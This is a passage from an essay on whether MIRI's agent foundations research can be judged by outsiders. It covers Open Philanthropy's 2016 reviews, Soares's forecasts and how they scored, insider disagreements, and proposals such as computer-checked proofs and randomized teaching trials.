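The delays paper did worst. The first external reviewer found gaps in its proof, and the second complained of "hand-waving" and was not convinced that every argument was correct. MIRI answered the first reviewer with clarifications from Taylor and added them to the paper. The clarifications supplied missing steps, and the main result still held.

The two specialists disagreed about how hard the work was. The first thought that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher with the right knowledge could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and would need a month or two to write out a correct argument. The second thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The first also listed nine relevant earlier works, including one from 2013 that already allowed delays to grow without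 limit, as long as they grew slowly enough. The second knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. Specialists can evidently miss relevant work in their own subject, so one referee's opinion can't be taken as the field's.

The first reviewer seems to have made a real mistake, which Soares pointed out. The reviewer asked why the authors had not used the exponentially weighted average, a standard method that combines forecasters' predictions and quickly reduces the influence of those with large losses. Soares replied that they had designed the coin-flipping example to show how this method fails. The paper explains the failure for a modified version, but a reader can check that the original method fails too. After a big batch of questions that all came up heads, it will assign a probability close to 1 to heads next time.

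The second reviewer had a subtler objection to the same example. The gambler can end up ahead in any particular run of flips, but before anyone flips the coins, the honest forecaster's expected loss is always smaller. If performance is measured by expected losses, as the reviewer said was standard, the example gives no reason to abandon the usual measure. This reviewer had clearly followed the argument closely. Soares did not respond to this point specifically, but he called the review "quite good" and said he agreed with nearly all of it.

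Soares quoted ten passages from the external reviews and agreed outright with five. The clearest misunderstandings he identified came from the first reviewer of the delays paper, who had also found the gaps in its proof. If the reviewers had mostly misunderstood the papers, Soares would have had much more to correct.

### One to three years of a graduate student

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-prover paper as a notable exception. The reviews of "Optimal Predictors" were very mixed, but nobody outside the process can check them because Open Philanthropy did not publish reviews of unpublished work.

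Open Philanthropy also asked its advisers how much productivity the papers represented overall, and summarized their answer as comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers considered the word "unsupervised" important, because a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time. The comparison was damning for MIRI, which had spent $1.65 million in 2015, even though the five results were only part of its output.

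One donor who gave to MIRI that year called the comparison "bemusingly unfair". Using doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford as a standard, the donor found it plausible that the work matched the output of some of the most talented of them, but thought the wording suggested a much lower bar. The donor also found the mention of supervision confusing. A supervisor can help a student fill in the details of an established field, but here there was no established field, and giving a new one good foundations is slower work. The donor would have been ecstatic to see results like MIRI's from a bright student who had been told to work on AI safety and come back in one to three years.

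The donor's main objection was that MIRI's contribution lay in stating problems precisely. Once a problem is stated precisely, its solution may be easy, so a reviewer who looks only at the solution will undervalue the work. The donor admired a paper that used MIRI's methods to give game theory a new foundation. That paper was not among the five results, perhaps because Christiano had co-written it.

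One of the advisers replied that the reviewers did care about building theory, and quoted the external reviews to show it. The first reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had asked whether its definitions suited the problem they were meant to capture. The adviser added that nobody can judge a definition without seeing what people can prove with it. The donor conceded the point, and concluded that the remaining disagreement was over whether MIRI was unclear because it was explaining a useful theory badly or because the theory was not useful. The donor, unlike Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

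The comparison is also hard to interpret because the results differed so much. One reviewer thought about 20 people could have started on the theorem-prover paper, while another thought a student could have derived the delays paper in a day or two. An average of such different results is weak evidence of whether MIRI could do excellent work. It is more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for more of the same, as Open Philanthropy was.

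### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. He offered four possible verdicts: "good", "bad", "meh" and "I don't know what this is". Soares gave percentages for the first three and warned that he had not thought too hard about them. These are his forecasts for the external reviewers:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
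| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Theorem-prover paper | 25% | 65% | 10% |

He thought another paper, on how agents can learn to predict each other, had at least a 40% chance of being rated "good", but Open Philanthropy did not review it.

Unfortunately, Soares left out the fourth verdict, which a reviewer without the necessary background might well have chosen. He did expect most readers of "Optimal Predictors" to say they could barely understand it, but none of the five published external reviews expresses that much confusion.

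Soares made some bolder predictions in his written comments. He gave a high probability to reviewers complaining that the delays paper ignored obvious simplifications from online learning, and explained that most of those simplifications would disconnect the paper from the problem MIRI cared about. The first external reviewer and an adviser both made complaints of this kind, and Soares said the adviser's was the response he had imagined. Because he predicted a specific objection and why it would miss the point, this is better evidence of a gap in background than a general warning that reviewers would be unimpressed.

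Other predictions failed. Soares said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delays result incorrect, or if reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers. One reviewer then wrote that because of problems in the delays proof, "the validity of the results cannot be established". Soares also expected most reviewers not to understand the theorem-prover paper, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel, but the one external reviewer understood it very well. In both cases, outsiders were more capable than he had expected, which counts against the strong thesis, at least for papers that specialists in an existing field can read.

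### How much a lukewarm review could show

Soares believed that MIRI was making progress, so his forecasts can be used as the probability of each verdict if he was right. Calculating a verdict's likelihood ratio also requires a forecast from someone who thought he was wrong.

Suppose that a skeptic had predicted 45% bad, 52% meh and 3% good for *Asymptotic Convergence*. These figures are invented, because no skeptic published a forecast. The likelihood ratios in favor of progress would then be:

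| Verdict | Soares | Invented skeptic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 35% | 45% | 0.8 to 1 |
| Meh | 57% | 52% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Good | 8% | 3% | 2.7 to 1 |

A funder who started out 50% confident that MIRI was making progress would move to 52% after a "meh" review, 44% after a "bad" one and 73% after a "good" one. Only a "good" review would have had much effect, and neither Soares nor the skeptic thought one was at all likely. On these figures, MIRI's warning was right, and a lukewarm review of this paper could hardly have changed a reasonable person's mind.

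But the result depends heavily on the invented numbers. Suppose a more confident skeptic had given a 70% chance of "bad". That is twice Soares's 35%, so one bad review would favor the skeptic by 2 to 1, and two would do so by 4 to 1 if the reviewers' errors were independent. The funder's 50% would then fall to 20%. Beckstead was wise to ask MIRI for predictions in advance, but the reviews would have been easier to interpret if he had also asked someone who doubted MIRI's work.

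Soares and Open Philanthropy also seem to have misunderstood each other about what the forecasts meant. Soares later wrote that he had meant these papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability, whoever read them. He had also meant that the advisers would need to discuss the details with MIRI to see why it thought the results were important. He believed Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that the external reviews would be weak evidence. So MIRI was surprised by how much weight the advisers' reviews carried, and Open Philanthropy hadn't expected that reaction.

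### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how close a forecast came to what happened. For each review, a verdict counts as 1 if the reviewer reached it and 0 if not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities forecast for the three possible verdicts. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst scores 2. Someone who knew nothing and gave every verdict one chance in three would always score 0.67.

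The reviewers did not use Beckstead's labels, so scoring Soares means assigning them. The theorem-prover review was plainly good, and both reviews of *Inductive Coherence* were close to "meh". If both reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* count as bad, the scores are:

- theorem-prover paper, good: 0.25² + 0.65² + (0.10 − 1)² ≈ 1.30
- *Inductive Coherence*, meh: 0.20² + (0.60 − 1)² + 0.20² = 0.24 for each of two reviews
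- *Asymptotic Convergence*, bad: (0.35 − 1)² + 0.57² + 0.08² ≈ 0.75 for each of two reviews

Soares's average score over the five reviews is about 0.66, almost the same as for a forecaster who knew nothing. But the reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* can be read in different ways. The first reviewer found serious problems in the proof but thought they were fixable, and considered the results new. The second review is hard to read as anything but bad, since the reviewer thought the paper added very little and would not lead to significant future work. If both reviews count as "meh", Soares's average improves to 0.48. If one counts as "meh" and the other as bad, it is 0.57.

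Five reviews of three papers are far too few to show whether Soares was a good forecaster. His score for the theorem-prover paper, which had only one external reviewer, makes up about two-fifths of his total in the worst case. Without that score, his average would be 0.50, or 0.28 with the kinder reading of the delays reviews. He also had some help with *Inductive Coherence*, because he had already seen AI conference referees' reactions to it and expected similar ones.

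The score measures how well Soares knew his readers, so even a perfect score would not have shown that MIRI was making progress. An author can correctly predict unenthusiastic reviews because he knows the paper is dull or because he thinks reviewers will miss its importance. Two of Soares's worst misses came from expecting too little of his reviewers.

### Whether more exposure changed minds

The external reviewers saw only papers, and MIRI had said from the start that this would not be enough. If MIRI was right, the people who had spent the most time with the work should have rated it most highly. Open Philanthropy noticed something like this among its advisers. Christiano, who had been thinking about relevant topics for the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's research.

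Christiano's history makes this hard to interpret. According to a comment under Dewey's assessment, he started out pursuing MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning. So the outsider who probably knew the work best had a higher opinion of it than the other advisers did, but chose to work on something else. This suggests that someone could understand the work well without sharing MIRI's priorities.

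Another commenter thought the four advisers might share a blind spot, because all of them had a background in machine learning or favored an approach based on it. The commenter named other people who knew MIRI's work well, including Kosoy and Abram Demski. But Kosoy had written one of the papers under review, and Demski had co-written *Inductive Coherence* and soon joined MIRI. It was hard to find people who knew the work in depth and had no stake in it.

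The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* had struggled to say why logical uncertainty mattered for safety, but changed their mind somewhat after talking to the other reviewers. They added an update with a possible argument. If a system can choose from an enormous range of models of the world, one of them is probably close to the truth, so the system's errors come mainly from its limited ability to compute with them. A theory of logical uncertainty might then help the system judge how unsure it should be. The adviser found this argument incomplete, because even a very complex model can be wrong in some subtle way, but thought the approach was worth exploring.

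The adviser now had a better reason to care about the subject, but still had a low opinion of the paper. The published review still says that the results hardly address the obstacle and that the technical contribution is slight. Soares should have expected roughly this, since he did not think the paper was particularly compelling on its own.

Dewey is the more important case because he and his colleagues put more than 100 hours into the arguments for agent design, counting their conversations with MIRI and the drafts they wrote. In 2017 he was still unconvinced. If agent design reached a high level of maturity while people did relatively little other alignment research, he thought there was about a 20% chance that it would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. He lowered this to around 10% to allow for other research, which he thought would probably leave less for agent design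 to contribute. MIRI thought that without significant progress on these problems, advanced AI would very probably cause catastrophic harm.

How much this counts against MIRI depends on what happened during those hours. Dewey's interim summary, written midway through the review, revealed many miscommunications. Soares called this an illusion of transparency, meaning he had overestimated how clear he was being, and said it was completely his fault. He also said he addressed Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process.

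So the first half of Dewey's study was a poor test of whether understanding leads to approval. The summary gave Dewey and MIRI a chance to correct the misunderstandings, and he remained skeptical afterwards, which counts more against MIRI. But the corrections were incomplete, since he and MIRI were still misunderstanding each other in 2017. No one published a record of his opinion before he began, either, so there is no way to tell whether the 100 hours raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged.

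Lewis's explanation, that the research was weaker than MIRI believed, fits Dewey's verdict as well as inferential distance does. But it doesn't explain why a capable researcher had so much trouble restating the argument for the work. Either the argument was long and unfamiliar, or MIRI had not worked it out clearly enough to pass on. Soares partly accepted the second possibility, admitting that he had not clarified several of the concepts in his own head.

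Logical induction, the result MIRI rated most highly, was better received once it was a finished paper. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) reports "a very positive review" of it from a machine learning researcher. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes more of the funder's description, which says that the researcher was interested in AI safety and that at least one of the funder's close advisers rated the researcher as outstanding. Open Philanthropy did not publish the review, so nobody else can tell whether the researcher admired the mathematics, its use for safety, or something else. But a machine learning researcher would have been unlikely to recognize MIRI's progress if only people who had spent years on its problems could do so.

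## Whether insiders agree about what counts as progress

Suppose a few people say they can hear a whistle too high for anyone else to hear. Their neighbors can test this without hearing it themselves by putting the listeners in separate rooms, blowing the whistle at random moments, and comparing the times each listener writes down. If the times match, the listeners are hearing something.

If insiders in agent foundations can perceive progress that others miss, they should reach similar judgments independently. They should also sometimes judge that work has failed, including their own side's, because people who called everything progress would agree with each other perfectly whether or not they could recognize progress.

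Insiders' judgments can also match because of shared training. For centuries, physicians who had learned from the same ancient texts wrongly agreed that bleeding a patient helped a fever. Many insiders in agent foundations learned the subject from Yudkowsky's writings or from people who had read them, and they usually know each other's opinions before they publish their own. Nobody has published a test in which these insiders judged the same papers independently. The available evidence comes from public arguments, mostly in online forums.

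### Yudkowsky's verdict on the field

In a September 2021 chat with invited and mostly anonymous participants, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), one participant asked Yudkowsky how he felt about the AI safety community. He said that almost everybody was avoiding the hard problems and that, with a few exceptions, their work was "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He said people chose projects they knew would succeed and lead to a paper, and the paper then taught him nothing he couldn't have predicted.

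Yudkowsky named some exceptions. He thought Christiano was trying to have foundational ideas, but that all of them were wrong. He thought Olah, who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), was on a path to something important but would get far too little done far too late. He also credited Armstrong with good work on formalizing the shutdown problem and Taylor with quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random from, say, the top tenth of its options instead of always taking the one it rates highest.

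Yudkowsky gave some credit to researchers who were not his loyal followers, including Christiano and Olah. Both were among the four advisers Open Philanthropy relied on in 2016, and Christiano favored a rival agenda. But Yudkowsky credited them mainly with attempting the right thing, and thought neither was close to succeeding.

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety was not making real progress and had no "recognition function to distinguish real progress if it took place". He expected that giving the field a billion dollars would produce mostly noise, which would drown out what little progress was being made elsewhere. He thought almost everyone in the field chose to work on problems where they could appear to succeed.

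According to the strong thesis, people need years of work on the problems to recognize progress in agent foundations. Yudkowsky's view of the wider field is that even years of full-time alignment research are often not enough. If both are right, the only competent judges are Yudkowsky and the people he would vouch for. Comparing their verdicts would show little, because people who qualify by seeing the problem as he does are bound to agree with him. Outsiders can't check Yudkowsky's claim by asking alignment researchers in general, since it implies that most of them can't judge progress.

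Yudkowsky's claim could still be true. A lone critic of bleeding would have been right about the physicians, but patients could not have told that critic from a crank. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared patients bled early with patients bled late, and found that bleeding did much less good than doctors believed. This gave medicine the beginnings of a way for anyone who could count to recognize progress, but Yudkowsky did not offer an equivalent for alignment.

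### An objection to the word "fake"

An alignment researcher responded to the published chat with a long, self-described rant. The researcher complained that MIRI had spent years on decision theory and logic, found that it wasn't making progress, and then declared that everyone else's work was no good. Other people had written privately to say that Yudkowsky had ignored their results or called them trivial, although the results had surprised everyone else, including their authors.

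If Yudkowsky can foresee results that surprise the people who produce them, he could show it by writing his predictions down first. It was also unclear what he meant by "predictable", and another participant asked in what sense quantilization was *not* predictable. Someone gave the example of Abram Demski, who in 2018 had described a problem and its solution in about one sentence, which a DeepMind experiment later mostly confirmed. Someone might find the experiment dull for that reason, but the example doesn't help distinguish important ideas from obvious ones.

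The researcher later apologized for the comment's tone. The word "fake" had sounded like an accusation that people knew better and were pretending, but Yudkowsky seemed to mean that they were making an effort without really trying to solve the problem.

The two sides agreed more about particular people than their argument had suggested. The researcher's examples of good work included Christiano's and Armstrong's, as well as Wentworth's research on whether neural networks learn the same abstractions as people. A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky himself had singled out Christiano and Armstrong, and had liked one of Wentworth's posts enough to ask for it to be promoted in MIRI's newsletter. This overlap between opponents in an angry argument is evidence that they were responding to something real, but only modest evidence, because both sides already knew these prominent researchers.

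Insiders disagreed about how much experiments reveal about alignment. One machine learning researcher predicted that a typical person at MIRI would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he would, and offered to bet on it. Someone suggested testing whether larger models cope better or worse with unfamiliar data. Yudkowsky answered that neither result would address his main worry, that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behavior would. He and the experimenters could agree that a study was well done and still disagree about whether it was progress.

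### How much MIRI's slow progress should count

A calmer exchange took place in late 2021 under a research plan by Wentworth. He gave himself better than even odds of solving alignment in time, and expected researchers to settle on a set of questions and tools for studying agency within about five years. MIRI had worked on such problems for much longer and made slow progress, so he had to explain why he expected to do better.

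Wentworth answered that MIRI had mostly been trying to design an AI with certain good properties, whereas he wanted to understand agents of every kind, including bacteria and markets. His example was tiling agents, MIRI's name for agents that build successors like themselves. He saw an agent that copies itself with small changes as a basic model of evolution, which researchers could check against real organisms. MIRI had instead studied proof systems that prove things about other proof systems, which nobody would choose as a way to study evolution. He concluded that MIRI's slow progress was not strong evidence that agent foundations is hard.

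Garrabrant thought MIRI had always been aiming at agency in general. MIRI used proof-based agents because it could say something definite about them, even though real agents look very different. He divided MIRI's work into three eras, named after Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and himself. He said the people had changed almost completely from one era to the next, but their target had stayed roughly the same. He argued that this was because agency is a natural subject on which different thinkers converge, not because each group had passed its ideas to the next.

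If so, this is the kind of independent agreement that would support the insiders. But Garrabrant also said that he wrote *Embedded Agency*, a well-known account of the field's problems, by starting from what MIRI was already working on and looking for the reason someone would care about it. At least part of the continuity therefore came from MIRI's existing work.

Garrabrant and Wentworth traced their disagreement to reflection, meaning an agent's reasoning about itself. Garrabrant thought it might be central to agency, while Wentworth expected it to become much easier once researchers understood simpler agents. Garrabrant suggested that Wentworth should lower his expectations at least as much as if MIRI had worked on Wentworth's own problem for half as long. MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible researchers over a decade, so Wentworth would count about 20 researcher-years of slow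 progress instead of 40. Wentworth replied that this "all sounds right."

To illustrate the discount with invented numbers, suppose the problem is either tractable, with a 5% chance of a breakthrough per researcher-year, or hard, with a 1% chance, and that someone initially thinks the two equally likely. The probability that the problem is tractable falls from 50% to 16% after 40 researcher-years without a breakthrough, but only to 30% after 20. If even a tractable problem gives only a 2% chance per researcher-year, 20 years without a breakthrough lower the probability only to 45%. Garrabrant did not think the change should be very large, which makes sense if he expected four people to need a long time.

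Wentworth and Garrabrant provide the best available example of insiders checking each other's judgment. They initially disagreed, found a reason for their disagreement, and settled on a rough figure, and each endorsed the other's research. They also agreed on much of the record. Wentworth called MIRI's work great and a lot of it "downright brilliant", and thought the logical induction criterion belonged in a general theory of agency. Garrabrant referred to MIRI's "lack of progress" as a fact they both had to take into account.

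### Wentworth's postmortem

Three years later, Wentworth (2024) wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that his hope of the wider field settling on good questions and tools was "basically dead". He blamed other alignment researchers rather than the difficulty of his own problem, and compared most of them to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth's explanation is mainly about who stays in the field. In his example, Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even if someone has tampered with its sensors. She realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether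 or not their work is useful. Wentworth wanted to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, like many of those he had met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He said they could see ways to start on the hard problems, and that many were already making progress.

This account of selection is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone identify Bob, who also has results and feels that he is making progress. The distinction between him and the physicists rests on Wentworth's opinion that their results matter and his don't. Wentworth chose not to defend that opinion in the essay. He referred readers instead to his own earlier posts and to a piece by MIRI's Soares criticizing rival proposals, so his verdict may not be fully independent of MIRI's.

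Some of the sharpest replies came from people who valued theory. One of ILIAD's organizers called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and described work on debate, Bob's subject, as vitally important. Kosoy, who had written one of the papers reviewed in 2016, thought any serious approach to alignment depended on the broad goals of agent foundations. But in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, Kosoy accused MIRI of "echo-chamberism" and of neglecting earlier research out of hubris.

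Leo Gao, a machine learning researcher, pointed out that experts had also been poor at recognizing progress in AI capabilities. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and an important paper on how models improve with size went almost unnoticed when it came out. Gao thought interpretability might turn out to be similarly underrated. Wentworth largely agreed, saying interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seemed to be. Yudkowsky had said something similar about Olah.

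Readers who later reviewed the essay were also divided. One gave it −4 points, partly because most of it seemed to be a complaint that other researchers had different taste, and partly because the reviewer considered much "streetlighting" a sensible choice of solvable problems. Another gave it +4 and found many parts insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could also do great work by following their curiosity.

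### Benson-Tilsen's advice

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, was at least as severe. After about ten years on the hard problem, he wrote that most people "don't do real alignment research". He said the most important problems tend to be illegible, and that no list of them exists for newcomers to read. Wentworth wanted people who know a lot of applied mathematics, while Benson-Tilsen warned that anyone who talks only about "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will also be stumbling around under the streetlight. Both insiders used that metaphor to criticize the field for working on what is easy to study, but they disagreed about which work fits that description.

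When a reader asked what proper alignment research would be, Benson-Tilsen compared the task to getting to the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He said the leading alignment research was mostly like making nicer naked-eye sketches of the moon, while some interpretability work was like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. He compared most agent foundations work to "mathematicians screwing around". He thought this was healthy and would lead to something like calculus, which a moon mission needs, but only after a very long time. As far as he knew, nobody had found a way to solve the problem within fifty years.

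This is an insider's low estimate of his own field's pace. Under *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, a commenter suggested that he debate someone who rated such work more highly, perhaps Wentworth or Demski. He was willing, but said, "I truly don't know if we actually disagree". Even after a decade, he did not know whether other leading people in this very small field shared his view of its prospects.

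### MIRI's verdicts on its own work

MIRI has also reported its own failures. In December 2020 it announced limited progress on a group of projects begun in 2017, the research that had most excited its leaders, and said its leaders were looking for more promising paths. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get shut down. By 2024, when the Agent Foundations team left, he and Soares no longer expected such work to yield significant results in time.

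These statements can be read as honest judgment or as late confirmation of what outsiders had already said. The first reading is strongest for the 2020 statement. The projects begun in 2017 were separate from agent foundations, and MIRI had kept most of the results private, so outsiders had little to review. MIRI also depended on donations, which gave it a reason to keep quiet about disappointing results.

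The 2024 verdict looks much more like late confirmation, because Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised a similar doubt about timing eight years earlier. MIRI's leaders could have been sincere and still slower than these near-outsiders to see the problem. But they didn't concede everything their critics had said, since a result can be a real advance even if it arrives too late to help.

They were also pessimistic about nearly everyone else's research. People who expect almost everything to fail are likely to judge work negatively whether or not it is good, so their negative verdict on MIRI's own work is weaker evidence that they can tell the difference. Other insiders did not accept that verdict as final. The departing team carried on without MIRI, and Kosoy regretted that MIRI's admission of defeat had led many people to think any similar approach was doomed.

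### What disagreement can show

If two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 40% of the papers they both read, their error rates must add up to at least 40%, and their average accuracy is at most 80%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, because both judges can make the same mistake.

Insiders seem to agree reasonably well about which results are significant. Wentworth, who had his own research agenda, thought as highly of logical induction as you'd expect a colleague at MIRI to. But the machine learning researcher who reviewed it for Open Philanthropy was also very positive, so this agreement doesn't show that insiders can see something others can't.

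Insiders disagree much more about relevance. In 2021 Wentworth thought his plan would probably work in time, while Yudkowsky saw no way to succeed through hard work alone. Kosoy considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential, while Benson-Tilsen expects most of the work to take far too long. They were not all answering the same question, since their research and deadlines differed. But a donor who asked them whether agent foundations would help make AI safe in time would have heard answers ranging from "probably" to "almost certainly not", and some of those answers must be badly wrong. One or two insiders may be able to recognize what matters, but the donor would need to know which ones, and insiders disagree about that too.

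## What evidence of progress could be made public

A donor who cannot tell which insiders to believe needs evidence that doesn't depend on believing any of them. All evidence requires some trust in insiders, but several kinds require much less than accepting an insider's word does.

| Evidence | What it bears on | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proofs | Correctness | That the formal statement means what its authors intended |
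| Restating the case | Whether a critic has understood it | That insiders judge the restatement honestly |
| Teaching newcomers | Significance | That the course taught understanding rather than taste |
| Problems posed in advance | Correctness and significance | That the problems were worth solving |
| Predictions about real AI | Relevance | That later systems will resemble the ones tested |
| Checkable subproblems | Correctness and significance of the parts | That the parts add up to the whole |

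### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes how the proof assistant Lean does this with a small trusted program called the kernel. Nobody has to trust the proof itself, so it can come from an insider, a crank or an AI system. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions. With a checked proof of the main theorem in *Asymptotic Convergence*, Open Philanthropy's reviewer would not have had to search for gaps.

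AI made such proofs much easier to produce in 2026, including in open-source game theory, a part of agent foundations that studies programs that read each other's code before they play a game. In 2014 Yudkowsky, Christiano, Fallenstein and three co-authors described FairBot, which cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they might seem bound to wait for each other forever. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, found this theorem deeply surprising. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The proof system can therefore prove that if their cooperation is provable, they cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that they cooperate.

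*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* formalizes a version of this theory in Lean, with limits on how long a program may search for a proof. Its nine programs form 45 pairings, including each program with itself. People first proved the outcomes by hand, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 again on its own.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Andrew Critch and his co-authors had published as an open problem in 2022. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof, up to the same length, that its opponent will defect.

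Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns either program into the other. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. So if DupocBot can find a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, CupodBot can find a proof that DupocBot will defect. CupodBot would then defect, and DupocBot would have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system. So both searches fail, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates.

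Readers may well feel they could have thought of this argument themselves, a quality Yudkowsky attributed to good ideas. But the question had been in print for four years, which is public evidence that the answer wasn't obvious to anyone who had tried to find it. Duclaux and colleagues also refuted an example in the 2022 paper, so formal checking can refute researchers' claims as well as support them.

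The weak point is the statement of the theorem, because a proof assistant cannot guarantee that it means what the mathematician meant. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* stresses this, and Levine gives the example of a tool that correctly proves something weaker than its user intended. Critch and his co-authors had not specified a proof system. Duclaux and colleagues chose one that treats the symbols for the two actions exactly alike, which the mirror argument requires. The argument would not work as it stands in a system that coded cooperation as 0 and defection as 1.

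Agent foundations is especially prone to this problem because its main contributions are often definitions. A checked proof would not have answered the reviewer's question about why the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones. A hard theorem also used to be some evidence that its author could do what others couldn't, but it is much weaker evidence when an AI system may have written the proof.

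### Restating the case

Dewey's interim write-up revealed, more or less by accident, how badly he and Soares had misunderstood each other. An explain-back test would be a deliberate way to find such misunderstandings. An outsider writes out the case for the research, insiders mark the mistakes, and they repeat this until the insiders accept the result. Passing wouldn't show whether the research is good, but insiders could no longer dismiss a critic who passed for not understanding it.

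Insiders could keep finding fault with anything a skeptic writes, so an organizer could give them ten unsigned statements of the case for the agenda, five by colleagues and five by skeptics, and ask them to pick out the skeptics' five. If they do no better than chance, it would be hard for them to keep claiming that the skeptics don't understand the agenda. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a similar test for political opponents. But skeptics could produce a fluent paraphrase without understanding the agenda, particularly now that a language model can write one, so they should also have to answer new questions, such as which of two unfamiliar results the agenda's supporters would care about more.

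Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tried something related on a smaller scale in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected texts that defend a position, on subjects including AI safety and decision theory, along with critiques of them. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 for qualities such as its strength and whether it attacked a central point. In one test, four people separately scored 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their scores, and were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed.

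Many of the largest disagreements arose because raters read a text differently, and only three large ones remained at the end. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right.

People can separate understanding from agreement within a working day, at least for a single argument. Dewey and MIRI hadn't fully done this after more than 100 hours, but they were discussing a whole agenda. Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge that other raters might have agreed less.

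### Teaching newcomers

A skeptic who passes an explain-back test still contributes only one opinion. A trial could measure how learning the background affects people's judgment in general. Nobody has published such a trial for agent foundations, so the numbers here are invented.

A randomized trial could recruit 120 postdoctoral researchers in logic, learning theory and theoretical computer science who have no settled opinion of the field. All of them would accept paid places on a three-month course in AI safety theory before a lottery decides who studies what. Forty would learn agent foundations from its own researchers, forty would study a rival agenda for just as long, and forty would get no teaching until the trial is over. All 120 would then compare pairs of unpublished results in agent foundations, with names removed, and say which in each pair is the bigger advance. Several insiders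 would record their own answers beforehand without consulting each other, and only the pairs on which the insiders agree would count.

The participants choose between two results instead of rating each one, because people who have come to like a subject may rate everything in it more highly, but liking it doesn't help them pick the better of the two.

Suppose each person judges ten pairs, so that each group makes 400 choices. Guessing would match the insiders 50% of the time. If the untaught group matches them 55% of the time, the rival group 57% and the agent foundations group 70%, luck is a poor explanation, since chance would typically move each figure by only about 2.5 points. (That assumes the choices are independent. One easy pair could lift a whole group's score, so the organizers should use many different pairs.)

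Those results would support the weak thesis, because outsiders would have learned within months to see much of what insiders see. If all three groups scored about 70%, competent outsiders could already judge the work, and the missing background would explain little. Scores near 50% in all three groups would be harder to interpret, because the insiders might be agreeing about something unrelated to quality, or three months might be too short, as a believer in the strong thesis would expect.

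Some people will quit, and they will probably be the least impressed. The organizers should therefore pay everyone to judge the pairs, including those who quit, and count each person in the group the lottery assigned them to. If 30 people finish the agent foundations course and average 74%, while the ten who quit average 58%, the organizers should report 70% for all 40.

The worst danger is that the course passes on its teachers' taste. Medical students taught by physicians who practiced bloodletting would have matched their teachers' judgments very well. The trial therefore also needs questions whose answers don't depend on insiders' opinions. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) suggests two sources of such questions, though he proposes them for testing ways AI could help people evaluate research. Organizers can plant subtle mistakes in an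 argument and see who finds them, or hold back a recent result and see who can predict it.

Logical induction existed for months in 2016 before MIRI published it. During that time, someone could have tested newcomers by showing them a list of MIRI's open problems and asking which was closest to a major result, as long as the newcomers' teachers didn't know the answer either.

Paying 80 people for three months each takes 20 years of salary, half of the roughly 40 researcher-years that MIRI's visible team worked over a decade. With 15 people in each group, the two courses would take only seven and a half years of salary, and the typical error would rise only to about 4 points, which is still small enough to make a gap of 15 points clear.

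### Problems and predictions announced in advance

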